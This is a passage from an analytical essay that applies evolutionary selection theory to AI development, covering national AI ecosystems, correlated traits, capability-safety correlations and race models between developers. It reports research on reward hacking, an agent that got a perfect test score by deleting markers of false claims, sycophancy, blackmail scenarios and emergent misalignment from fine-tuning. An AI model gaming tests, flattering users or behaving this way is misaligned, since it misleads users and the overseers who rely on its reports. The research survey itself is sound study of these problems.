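| Trait | United States | China | European Union | What keeps it in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Most leading developers keep their best models closed | Many leading developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish weights | Mistral, the best-known developer, publishes many of its models | Business strategy |
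| State direction | The government acts mainly as a customer, funder and regulator of chip exports | National plans set goals, and state funds invest | The EU and its members fund shared computing centres | Budgets and agencies |
| Legal duties | State laws and sector rules, but no general federal AI law | Public chatbots need a security assessment and registration | The AI Act sets duties for developers, with fines | Statutes and enforcement |

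Business strategy is the least durable of these. A developer with few chips to serve foreign customers can still reach them by giving its weights away. Because this openness is a response to a shortage, the developer may keep its next model closed if it gets more chips.

Laws last longer, but they don't apply only to one country's developers. The EU's AI Act also covers American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe. If those companies use one version of a model everywhere, the Act also affects users outside Europe. The companies redesign their models to comply, so the models change without European developers gaining market share.

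### What crosses borders

The flows between ecosystems differ in what they carry. Some spread traits, some add capacity to grow, and open weights do both.

| Flow | Traits it carries | Effect on capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Everything the model has learned | Saves the recipient most of the cost of training |
| Published methods | Part of a training recipe | Saves research time |
| Engineers | Skills and habits, including unpublished ones | The old country loses a worker and the new one gains one |
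| Capital | None, unless investors set conditions | Pays for staff and computing power |
| Chips | None | Allow more and larger training runs |

A single model can combine work from several countries. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 model to train versions of Llama, whose weights the American company Meta had published. DeepSeek then published the new weights, so developers anywhere could build on them.

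Since October 2022, American export controls have limited sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These controls can preserve a difference in computing power, but they don't stop Chinese developers from reading American papers or using American open weights. The policy has changed quickly. In 2025, the American government blocked and then allowed sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips.

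Publishing weights makes countries' AI capabilities more equal, because anyone can copy the weights and the developer can't take them back. The size of this effect depends on how far open models trail closed ones. If they trail by six months, a country whose lead rests on closed models has about that long before its rivals can download an equally good model. If they trail by two years, the lead could last through several releases.

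#### The same models with opposite results

Because model weights cross borders, the direction of selection can depend on whether one groups models by country or by ancestor. Suppose the United States and China have ten models each, and two of the American models and eight of the Chinese ones are open, so the overall open share is 50%. In the next generation, American developers have more chips and release 15 models, three of them open, while Chinese developers release ten, eight of them open. The open share falls to 44%.

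Now suppose American developers built five of their 15 models on Chinese open weights and kept four of those five closed. All the other models descend from models in their own country.

| | By country | By descent |
|---|---|---|
| Successors of American models | 15 | 10 |
| Successors of Chinese models | 10 | 15 |
| Selection between countries | −6 points | +6 points |
| Selection within countries | 0 | +4 points |
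| Transmission | 0 | −16 points |
| Total change in the open share | −6 points | −6 points |

Selection seems to work against openness when models are counted by country, but it favours openness when they are counted by descent, because open models leave more successors. The decline in openness comes from developers who close the models they build. Neither count shows that users prefer closed models. The United States released more models only because it had more chips.

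### How states select among their own developers

A government can favour some of its own developers by buying from them, subsidising them, licensing their products or restricting the others. This is selection within a country, so it belongs to the Price equation's term for developers within nations, even when the government aims to beat another country.

The Pentagon cut Anthropic off from government sales over the limits the company sought on military use. In doing so, it punished one specific trait, whereas most customers judge a model by how useful it is to them.

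A government's influence still depends on how much of the market it controls. Suppose a similar exclusion costs a developer 15% of its revenue, but its other sales are growing fast enough to quadruple in eight months. Its revenue would recover in about a month. The same loss could ruin a developer with flat sales. The exclusion could also have an effect beyond the lost revenue if competitors saw it and dropped similar limits from their own contracts. That would be redesign in response to a threat, and it wouldn't require any developer to shrink.

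China relies more on licensing. Since 2023, developers of generative AI services for the public have had to meet content rules, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and registration. These requirements keep services that fail them off the market, but they stop selecting among developers once all of them comply. Most of their effect probably comes from changes developers make before they apply.

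Subsidies, much like investors' capital, can keep a struggling developer in business or speed up the growth of one that is already ahead. A government may support a struggling developer for reasons of national prestige.

### Why two or three countries are too few

If only two countries compete, every trait on which they differ correlates perfectly with success. Suppose the United States grows faster than China. Closed weights, private capital, the English language and a presidential system would then all have a correlation of 1 with growth. With three countries, if a trait and growth are unrelated and both normally distributed, their correlation is still at least 0.5, positive or negative, two-thirds of the time, and at least 0.9 about 29% of the time.

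More years of data would help less than one might expect, because countries keep most of their laws, languages and alliances from one year to the next. Ten years of figures for two countries therefore provide far fewer than ten independent comparisons. Chance events also affect a whole country at once, as drift affects any small population.

Imitation and planning are just as hard to separate from selection. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025. OpenAI announced in March that it intended to publish an open-weight model, and it published two in August. The American government's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models, but it came out in July, too late to have been OpenAI's original reason. OpenAI may have been responding to DeepSeek's success, to customers who wanted to run models themselves, or to both. Only a response to DeepSeek's success would be an example of the third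 route of cultural group selection.

Cultural group selection therefore suggests ways national practices might spread, but it does not yet explain how AI ecosystems came to differ. The New Guinea estimate covers 20 to 40 human generations. Large language models have existed for less than one generation, and in that time neither the American nor the Chinese ecosystem has collapsed or produced daughter ecosystems.

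Individual rules would be easier to study than whole national ecosystems because more countries can adopt them. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024, a few months after the EU's took effect. If dozens of other countries pass such laws, researchers could check whether they copy the rules of countries where AI is thriving. This wouldn't show whether the rules had helped AI thrive there.

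### Selection on the rules of Minecraft communities

*Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drives of the institutional evolution in online communities* (Zhong, Frey and Hilbert, 2022) uses data on thousands of similar groups that often fail, which national comparisons lack. The groups are servers for the video game Minecraft, each with its own community of players. Administrators install plugins, small programs that enforce rules such as who may enter an area or how players trade. The researchers collected data from 370,000 servers between November 2014 and November 2016 and analysed roughly 14,000 of them. The median server lasted nine weeks.

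They sorted the rules into four types: administration, information, communication and economy. A server's trait was the share of its rules of a given type, and its fitness was its membership growth relative to other servers. They then used the Price equation to separate selection from all other influences.

| Type of rule | Selection | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Positive | Negative |
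| Information | Positive | Not clearly different from zero |
| Communication | Not clearly different from zero | Not clearly different from zero |
| Economy | Not clearly different from zero | Not clearly different from zero |

So servers with many administrative rules tended to grow, while other influences reduced the use of such rules. Zhong and colleagues call these influences "stochastic", which is misleading because they include administrators deliberately trying something new or disliking a kind of rule. Such choices should be classed as redesign rather than chance.

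The evidence is also weaker than a sample of 14,000 servers would suggest. The researchers estimated selection by fitting a line to 23 points, one for each date. The line related a rule type's overall reach to how much its use varied between servers. This method assumes that the link between rules and growth stayed the same for two years. The researchers also excluded about 70,000 servers that survived less than a month, which removed many of the failures through which selection would act. They acknowledge that causation could run in either direction, because a growing server may need more administrative rules.

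In a second calculation, Zhong and colleagues let conditions change over time and worked out which mix of rules would make each type spread fastest in the long run. In the calculation, administrative rules spread fastest when used alone, but information rules spread fastest in a mix of about 70% information rules and 30% others. The researchers had to divide the two years into good and bad periods for centralised rules, and they describe their method as relatively arbitrary.

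Despite these faults, other researchers could in principle repeat the study and improve it. They could compute the covariance separately for each month, include the short-lived servers that the study left out, test the result on another game, or assign rules to new servers at random and see which servers grow. None of this is possible with two or three national ecosystems.

### Number of ecosystems, turnover, inheritance and the tie to success

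Two national ecosystems, those of the United States and China, compete across the whole range of frontier AI. The European Union is a third if one counts markets and laws as well as leading developers.

Turnover among national AI ecosystems is very slow. Neither of the two leading ecosystems has replaced the other since large language models appeared, although shares of computing power or users can shift within a few years and governments can reverse a chip policy within months. At the median extinction rate for New Guinea clans, one of two ecosystems would go extinct about every 75 years.

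Laws, universities and public agencies can pass on a country's practices for decades, which is longer than most developers have existed. Business strategies such as publishing model weights are easier to drop. Models inherit traits from models built in other countries, so one country's technical traits soon spread to others.

A country's success in AI depends on its chips, electricity, capital and skilled workers. No one knows whether it also depends on how cautious or honest the country's models are, and comparing two or three countries isn't enough to find out.

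## Traits that change because they are tied to what is selected

Honesty or caution could become more or less common among AI models even if no engineer, customer or government selects for it, because a trait also changes when it is correlated with another trait that affects success.

The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with a child's toy in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). The toy contains balls of several sizes and a stack of plates with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. Only the smallest balls, which are all green, can fall through every plate. Sober says there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because size lets a ball through and colour makes no difference.

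The covariance in the Price equation measures selection of a trait, so it would be positive for greenness. If honest models gain users, the covariance between honesty and success is positive whether users value honesty or the honest models happen to be the cheapest.

### Shared causes and hitchhiking

Two traits can occur together because one cause affects both. For example, a language model that writes out its working gives longer answers and makes fewer arithmetic mistakes. Traits can also occur together only because successors inherit them together. A bacterium copies its whole genome when it divides, so a helpful mutation spreads along with any other mutations in the same cell, which biologists call hitchhiking.

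A model's weights are passed on together, much like a bacterial genome. Suppose the checkpoint that is best at programming also gives overconfident medical advice. If engineers build the next model from it, the new model inherits the overconfidence, even though that trait didn't help the checkpoint get selected.

If the overconfidence only hitchhiked, engineers can train it away and lose little programming skill, but if a shared cause produces both traits, changing one will tend to change the other. The false claims that El and Zou found after training models for audience approval are hard to classify because they may have helped to win approval or may have been a side effect of fine-tuning.

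### Lande and Arnold's equation

In 1983, the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to separate selection for a trait from selection of it when researchers can measure several traits. With two traits, the method fits this equation to the data:

w/w̄ = 1 + β₁(z₁ − z̄₁) + β₂(z₂ − z̄₂) + error

β₁ is the effect of the first trait on relative fitness when the second stays fixed, and β₂ is the reverse. Together they form the selection gradient, β. Contextual analysis uses the same kind of regression, with a group's average as one of the traits.

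Substituting this equation into the Price equation's covariance gives the change in each trait. If successors inherit both traits fully,

Δz̄ = Gβ

or, written out,

Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz̄₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

G is the covariance matrix of the traits, with variances G₁₁ and G₂₂ and covariance G₁₂. In biology, G includes only the genetic variation that offspring inherit. Even if the second trait has no effect on fitness (β₂ = 0), it changes by G₁₂β₁, which is its correlated response.

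In the earlier example of ten seeds, picking the winner raised true capability by 1.09 standard deviations. When both traits are measured in standard deviations, their covariance equals their correlation. A side trait with a correlation of 0.4 to capability therefore rises on average by 0.4 × 1.09, or about 0.44 standard deviations. In about a third of such choices, the winner would have less of the side trait than the average candidate.

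An analyst who measured both traits would find a gradient of 1.09 for capability and zero for the side trait, and would correctly conclude that nobody was selecting for the side trait. With data on the side trait alone, the analyst would find a gradient of 0.44 and might conclude that the developer wanted it. The method can therefore distinguish selection for one trait from selection of a correlated trait only if the data include the trait being selected for. The method also fits a straight line, and G can change as selection proceeds.

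### A simulated market that charged for tokens

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlated response in AI agents. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. The agents all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each round, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

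The agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes were free but each token of output cost one unit. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the software picked one of the five most profitable agents at random, and Claude wrote a variation of that agent's prompt. The agents never learned the payment rules or their own results, and Claude didn't know the rules when it rewrote the prompts, so no agent could adapt on purpose.

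To break even, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right in the market that charged for mistakes, or answer in 100 tokens in the market that charged for tokens. An agent that used the starting average of about 309 tokens went bankrupt in the fifth round.

The researchers ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral version ten times. It had no payments, and each round the software replaced two random agents with rewritten copies of other random agents.

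| Condition | Correct answers, round 1 | Correct answers, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Charging for tokens made the agents brief but also cut their accuracy from 37% to 10%. The prompts that spread contained instructions to skip the working. One began "You are a silent calculator", and another included "Silence is mandatory". In the market with fines for mistakes, successful prompts included instructions to work step by step and double-check.

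The neutral version shows the effect of rewriting without selection, which corresponds to the Price equation's transmission term. Accuracy also rose in this version, from 38% to 67%, and answers grew longer. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.12 and 0.13), but ten runs could easily miss a real effect. Claude may tend to make prompts more thorough whenever it rewrites them.

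If so, rewriting caused part of the 57-point rise in the market that fined mistakes. Final accuracy there was still significantly higher than in the neutral version, by 27 points, but answer length did not differ significantly. Subtracting the whole neutral rise would probably understate the effect of selection, because this market replaced only 0.74 agents per round, so rewriting had less opportunity to affect accuracy. In the market that charged for tokens, selection had to overcome any tendency of rewriting to raise accuracy, and final accuracy was 57 points lower than in the neutral version.

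Accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral version (0.78), so selection did not create it. It comes from the way the model does arithmetic, which makes this a case of shared cause.

Hitchhiking could have happened in the same experiment. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. Any quirk in that founder's prompt could have spread along with the prompt's brevity, unless a later rewrite removed the quirk.

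The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and the researchers chose two traits they already knew to be linked. It therefore shows that selection can damage a trait that has no price, but not how often this happens or how often it would be a surprise. The market for tokens also paid as much for wrong answers as for right ones. Customers who check answers would avoid agents that give wrong ones, though Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in some fields people can't check or don't bother. They did not test a market that priced both traits, which would be closer to most real markets.

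### Emergent misalignment as a shared cause

Training can also change traits that nobody intended to change. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight questions Betley's team had selected but 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance.

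Later work reproduced the effect but found large differences between models. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed it in GPT-4o. Among their open models, only those with more than 200 billion weights became misaligned with both seeds, and larger models were more susceptible overall (r = 0.67). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear link between size and susceptibility among eight open models, and the most susceptible had 14 billion weights. The two results are compatible, because the largest model in the second study had only 70 billion weights and most of its 13 datasets contained something other than insecure code. The second study also used a single seed for each combination of model and dataset.

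Several experiments suggest a shared cause inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and found a "toxic persona" pattern that was active in every misaligned model examined. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar results in four open models and traced the patterns to web pages about villains and domination, which suggests that models learn such characters in pre-training.

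Nadaf tested the explanation by blocking a group of persona patterns while a model with 14 billion weights trained on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking an equally large random group changed nothing. Adding the patterns to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time without fine-tuning. But blocking the patterns also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, as one would expect if both behaviours had the same cause.

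The cause also seems similar across subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models, each trained on bad advice about a different subject (medicine, finance or sports), that gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of unrelated prompts. The financial and sports models also became more likely to produce misaligned answers that the medical model had written.

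Some tasks are more tightly tied to misalignment than others. With insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein could usually stop training after the model had learned most of the task and before it became misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap with risky financial advice by varying how the learning rate changed during training. None of their schedules produced a clearly better-aligned model that had learned the advice equally well. This may be because bad advice is closer to general harmfulness than bad code is.

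Emergent misalignment differs from a correlated response in evolution because gradient descent changes one model instead of choosing among several. Lande and Arnold's matrix describes differences between variants in a population. Insecure code and malice might be closely tied when a model trains on insecure code, but nearly uncorrelated among the candidates a developer compares for release. The developer therefore can't use the fine-tuning experiments to estimate G₁₂ for a release decision.

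Unlike a genetic correlation in plant breeding, the tie also depends on what the training seems to mean. When Betley's team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared, though Nadaf did not see this difference in the smaller model's answers. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar effect for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test. Models that learned to reward hack became more misaligned, while those that never learned it did not. But when the training prompts presented the hacking as acceptable, misalignment stayed about as low as in models that had never hacked.

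### Subliminal learning as hitchhiking

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger way for traits to pass between models, which they call subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
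3. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud's team found that the preference passed on when the student and the teacher came from the same base model.

This resembles genetic hitchhiking. A preference for cats doesn't help a model continue number sequences, but a developer who chose the teacher for its numbers would get the preference too. Using a student from a different base model breaks the link, much as sexual reproduction can separate two genes that had been inherited together.

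The mechanisms are less alike. A hitchhiking gene passes to the offspring as a physical copy, but the student receives only numbers and has to rebuild the preference from statistical traces in them. The model's representations of certain numbers and of the word "cat" may overlap, so that making those numbers more likely also makes "cat" more likely. The two changes would then have a shared cause in the student's weights, even though the trait looks like a hitchhiker to someone following the lineage.

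Nief and colleagues also found that the effect was fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the matching system prompt and 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

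These results make subliminal learning a less likely route for traits to spread between large commercial models, at least where developers train all the weights. They don't rule it out, because Cloud's team also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Nief and colleagues also studied small open models and harmless preferences, such as favourite animals, trees and bands. Traits hitchhike much more reliably through ordinary reuse of weights.

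### Whether safety scores rise with capability

Developers select strongly for capability, so its correlation with safety affects whether safety improves or worsens. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined scores on a dozen standard tests into one measure of capability and compared it with safety tests across chat models. The correlation was +0.82 for a test of recognising ordinary moral norms and +0.81 for a test of avoiding common misconceptions. For resistance to sycophancy it was −0.67, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

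The models in that study are old, but its distinction between moral knowledge and behaviour is still useful. A more capable model knows more about ethics, as it does about most subjects, but it does not necessarily act on that knowledge.

Newer tests focus on behaviour, and their correlations with capability are weaker and less stable. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' tendency to take unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and rank on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores on two tests of academic knowledge with how well they avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and how well they refused disguised harmful requests.

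| Safe behaviour | Correlation with capability, 21 models | After adding newer and other models | Effect of raising capability by 1.09 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 (40 models) | −0.48, then −0.17 |
| Refusing disguised harmful requests | +0.08 | +0.34 (41 models) | +0.09, then +0.37 |

The last column applies the earlier calculation to these correlations and gives the results in standard deviations of safety. On the larger set of models, selection for capability would slightly worsen the first behaviour and improve the second. The margins of error are wide, and neither change between the two sets was statistically significant. Small samples can mislead badly. In the same study, the correlation between two safety tests was −0.64 among seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 among 18.

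These correlations also compare models from different developers, whereas a release team chooses among its own candidates. Within single developers, the correlations between capability and safety were sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

A model's developer predicted its safety better than its capability did. After adjustment for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in how well they refused disguised requests. This calculation covers only seven developers. If the pattern holds more widely, customers who choose a developer for its programming tools also spread that developer's safety practices, good or bad.

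### Selecting on two traits at once

The obvious remedy is to choose candidates for both capability and safety. Suppose a developer can measure both exactly and picks the best of ten candidates, either by capability alone or by the sum of the two scores. The table gives the expected gains in standard deviations.

| Correlation between capability and safety | By capability alone | By the sum of both scores |
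|---|---|---|
| +0.34 | Capability +1.54, safety +0.52 | Both +1.26 |
| 0 | Capability +1.54, safety 0 | Both +1.09 |
| −0.44 | Capability +1.54, safety −0.68 | Both +0.81 |

With a correlation of −0.44, selecting for both capability and safety gives up nearly half of the gain in capability but turns a safety loss of 0.68 into a gain of 0.81. To get the full 1.54 in capability as well, the developer would need more than 300 candidates instead of ten. Selecting for more traits reduces the gain in each. With nine uncorrelated traits of equal weight, each would gain only about 0.51.

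Changing the training can take fewer resources than choosing among more candidates, because it can weaken the tie between a trait and what is selected. Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3% of its usual value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used only 200 harmless examples to realign a model that had been trained on insecure code. Both remedies require someone to notice the misalignment first.

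A trait that nobody measures can't affect the developer's choice, so it changes only through its correlations with measured traits. Suppose the trait has a correlation of −0.4 with capability and none with the safety score. Choosing by the sum of the two scores lowers the trait by 0.44 standard deviations, while choosing by capability alone lowers it by 0.62. Adding the safety test slows the decline only because it weakens selection for capability. OpenAI was in a similar position with its April 2025 GPT-4o update, when it had safety tests but none for sycophancy.

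A broad safety score can miss changes in particular behaviours. Domingues and colleagues scored their fine-tuned models on eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination, and on the eight general questions that most studies use. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the general questions but clearly increased discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical general scores, 68% differed substantially on at least one behaviour. A developer that selected on the general score would treat such models as equally safe.

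A safety test can also reward something other than safety. In one test in the study by Wang, Han and colleagues, models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would outscore five of the 21 models, even though all five can tell the difference to some extent. Selecting on that score would favour a tendency to answer "unsafe" as well as the ability to judge correctly.

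Developers can't test for a trait that nobody has thought of, but they can keep the weights of the candidates they reject. If someone later devises a test for the trait, developers can run it on both the winners and the rejected candidates. A consistent gap between the two groups over many choices would show that selection had been moving the trait.

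## When selection at one level opposes selection at another

A trait can help at one level and harm at another. In the Price equation, selection at two levels conflicts when a trait's covariance with fitness is positive at one level and negative at the other. Caution is such a trait in the example of developers A and B.

A covariance near zero doesn't count as conflict between levels. For example, the BERT models that relied on shared words scored about as well as the others on the standard test, so choosing models by score barely affected how common that shortcut was.

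Conflict between levels of selection also requires several units at each level. There is only one AI industry and one world, so competition can't favour a safe industry over a dangerous one. If a developer gains by cutting safety while everyone shares the risk, selection among developers works against a common interest, and no selection at a higher level opposes it.

### Williams's rule

The biologist George C. Williams argued in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that a trait can evolve for the good of a group only through selection among groups. Wilson (2024) extends this to any number of levels in *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*. An adaptation at any level requires selection at that level, and selection at lower levels tends to undermine it. In cancer, for example, cells that divide faster than their neighbours take over until the body dies, and they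 die with it. Similarly, Hintze's mutant won nearly every draw and then ended its population.

Williams also claimed that selection among groups is nearly always weak. Wilson accepts the rule but rejects this claim, and thinks biologists have to compare the levels case by case. He has argued for group selection for decades, so he isn't neutral, but the rule doesn't depend on how strong group selection usually is.

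Wilson uses beavers and mites to show what evidence the rule requires. Beavers flood land, which protects them from predators and may also increase the variety of species. The variety could be a by-product of what helps beavers, so it doesn't show that selection among ecosystems produced it. By contrast, selection among communities can favour restraint in mites that ride on beetles, because each beetle carries its own community of mites, and a community that harms its beetle sends out fewer descendants. In Wilson's study of burying beetles, the mites neither harmed nor helped their hosts.

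A well-behaved AI industry could be a by-product, like the beavers' ponds. It would then last only as long as good behaviour happened to benefit each developer. People can also design rules for a whole industry without choosing among rival industries. But the second half of Williams's rule still applies, because a developer that evades a costly rule gains an advantage over those that obey it.

### Muir's hens

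*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) details the caged-hen experiment mentioned earlier. Starting with White Leghorn hens in 1982, Muir housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a whole. A hen therefore gained nothing by laying more eggs at her cagemates' expense. Housing relatives together also made the cages differ more, which strengthens selection among them. For comparison, he kept an unselected line in single cages.

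Deaths in the shared cages fell sharply and egg output per hen more than doubled, mostly because the hens lived longer. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days of the year, while the rate of laying rose only from 52 to 68 eggs per 100 hen-days. Most of the improvement in survival had happened by the third generation.

Wilson contrasts these hens with a line bred from the most productive hen in each cage. Citing a 2010 paper by Muir and colleagues, he reports that after five generations those hens were killing each other and egg production had collapsed, because the best layer in a cage was usually the worst bully. The 1996 experiment compared the selected families only with unselected hens, so on its own it shows the effect of selecting cages but not of selecting individuals.

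Wilson adds that most breeders had treated egg-laying as a property of the individual hen, although it depended heavily on her neighbours. Engineers who select AI agents that work in teams could make the same mistake if they score each agent only on its own output.

### Conflict without bullying

In the cages, some hens did well by harming others. Warrell, Alesiani and colleagues (2024), in *Variational methods for Learning Multilevel Genetic Algorithms using the Kantorovich Monad*, show that levels can conflict without any such harm. In their model, a group's fitness is the sum of its members' fitness plus a bonus, of strength κ, for how similar the members are. At each step, the program picks a level at random, and the units at that level compete within their groups, reproducing in proportion to their fitness.

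If κ is zero, a group is worth exactly the sum of its members. Warrell and colleagues prove that expected fitness then never falls at any level. If κ is above a certain value, every level except the highest one that reproduces has some population state in which average fitness tends to fall.

Suppose, for example, that customers pay extra for developers whose models all behave alike. Developer A has two identical models with a fitness of 0.4 each. Developer B has one such model and a better one with a fitness of 0.6. A gets the whole bonus, and B gets half because its two models differ completely. If the whole bonus is κ = 4, A's fitness is 0.8 + 4 = 4.8 and B's is 1.0 + 2 = 3.0. Competition between the models within B raises the better model's expected share of all models from 25% to 30%, but competition between the developers lowers it to 19%.

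In this example, the levels conflict whenever κ is above 0.4, because A then does better than B. But if both kinds of competition are equally common, the better model becomes rarer only when κ is above 2.8. Between 0.4 and 2.8, it becomes more common despite the conflict.

At the highest level that reproduces, whether average fitness can tend to fall depends on details such as group size. Warrell and colleagues show that in a case with two types of member and groups of two, average group fitness never tends to fall, however large κ is. Larger groups can have states in which it does, though the paper is inconsistent about whether this begins at five members or six. The proofs leave out mutation, so they don't cover redesign.

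### Four pairs of levels in AI

The table shows where selection on AI at neighbouring levels might conflict. In the last two rows, the higher level has only one unit, so the final column describes a shared interest instead of a covariance.

| Levels | Trait | Effect on success at the lower level | Effect at the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and model | Exploiting flaws in a test | Positive (documented) | Negative for usefulness (conjecture) |
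| Model and developer | Flattering users | Positive (documented) | Negative for reputation (partly documented) |
| Developer and industry | Delaying work for safety | Negative (conjecture, with some contrary evidence) | Lower risk for everyone (conjecture) |
| Country and world | Slowing national AI development | Negative (conjecture) | Lower risk for everyone (conjecture) |

**Run and model.** The self-modifying agent got a perfect test score by removing the markers for false claims. A user who relied on that agent would be worse off, but nobody has tracked whether models that exploit tests lose users once they are on the market.

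**Model and developer.** OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that users in the A/B test had liked. The withdrawal shows that OpenAI thought the update was bad for the company, but not that the company had lost customers. Some users later protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, so a milder form of the same warmth may help both the model and its developer.

**Country and world.** A delay can weaken a developer's competitive position more than its country's. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, while American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of the lead over China. If every American developer delayed by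 six weeks, their order would stay the same and only the national lead would shrink. These estimates don't show whether a smaller lead would harm the country.

The conflict between developers and the industry has received much more attention, and both the theory and the recent evidence are more detailed.

### A model of a race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

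Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and those wins become riskier, at a cost of ε/n. Gain and loss balance when

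s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more. The table applies their formulas to μ = 1, where differences in capability matter as much as differences in safety, and gives the probability of a disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
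| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this table, the risk rises with more teams, more enmity and more knowledge of capabilities. Knowledge raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when cutting safety is worthwhile. If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so it chooses less safety when its lead is smaller.

If capability matters much more than safety for winning, the risk falls, and adding teams can lower it further. With μ = 6, an enmity of 0.5 and private knowledge, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut safety in this case and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

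In the model, safety always slows a team down and only the first AI matters. It leaves out customers who avoid careless developers and courts that fine them. It therefore shows that even teams that fear a disaster may accept a large risk of causing it if caution is a disadvantage, but it can't show that caution is a disadvantage among real developers.

### Anthropic's policy change of February 2026

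In its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic pledged to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The pledge didn't depend on what other developers did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

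The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, makes the commitment to delay depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic clearly leads in highly capable models, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If all competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay until it can.
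- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also afford, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.
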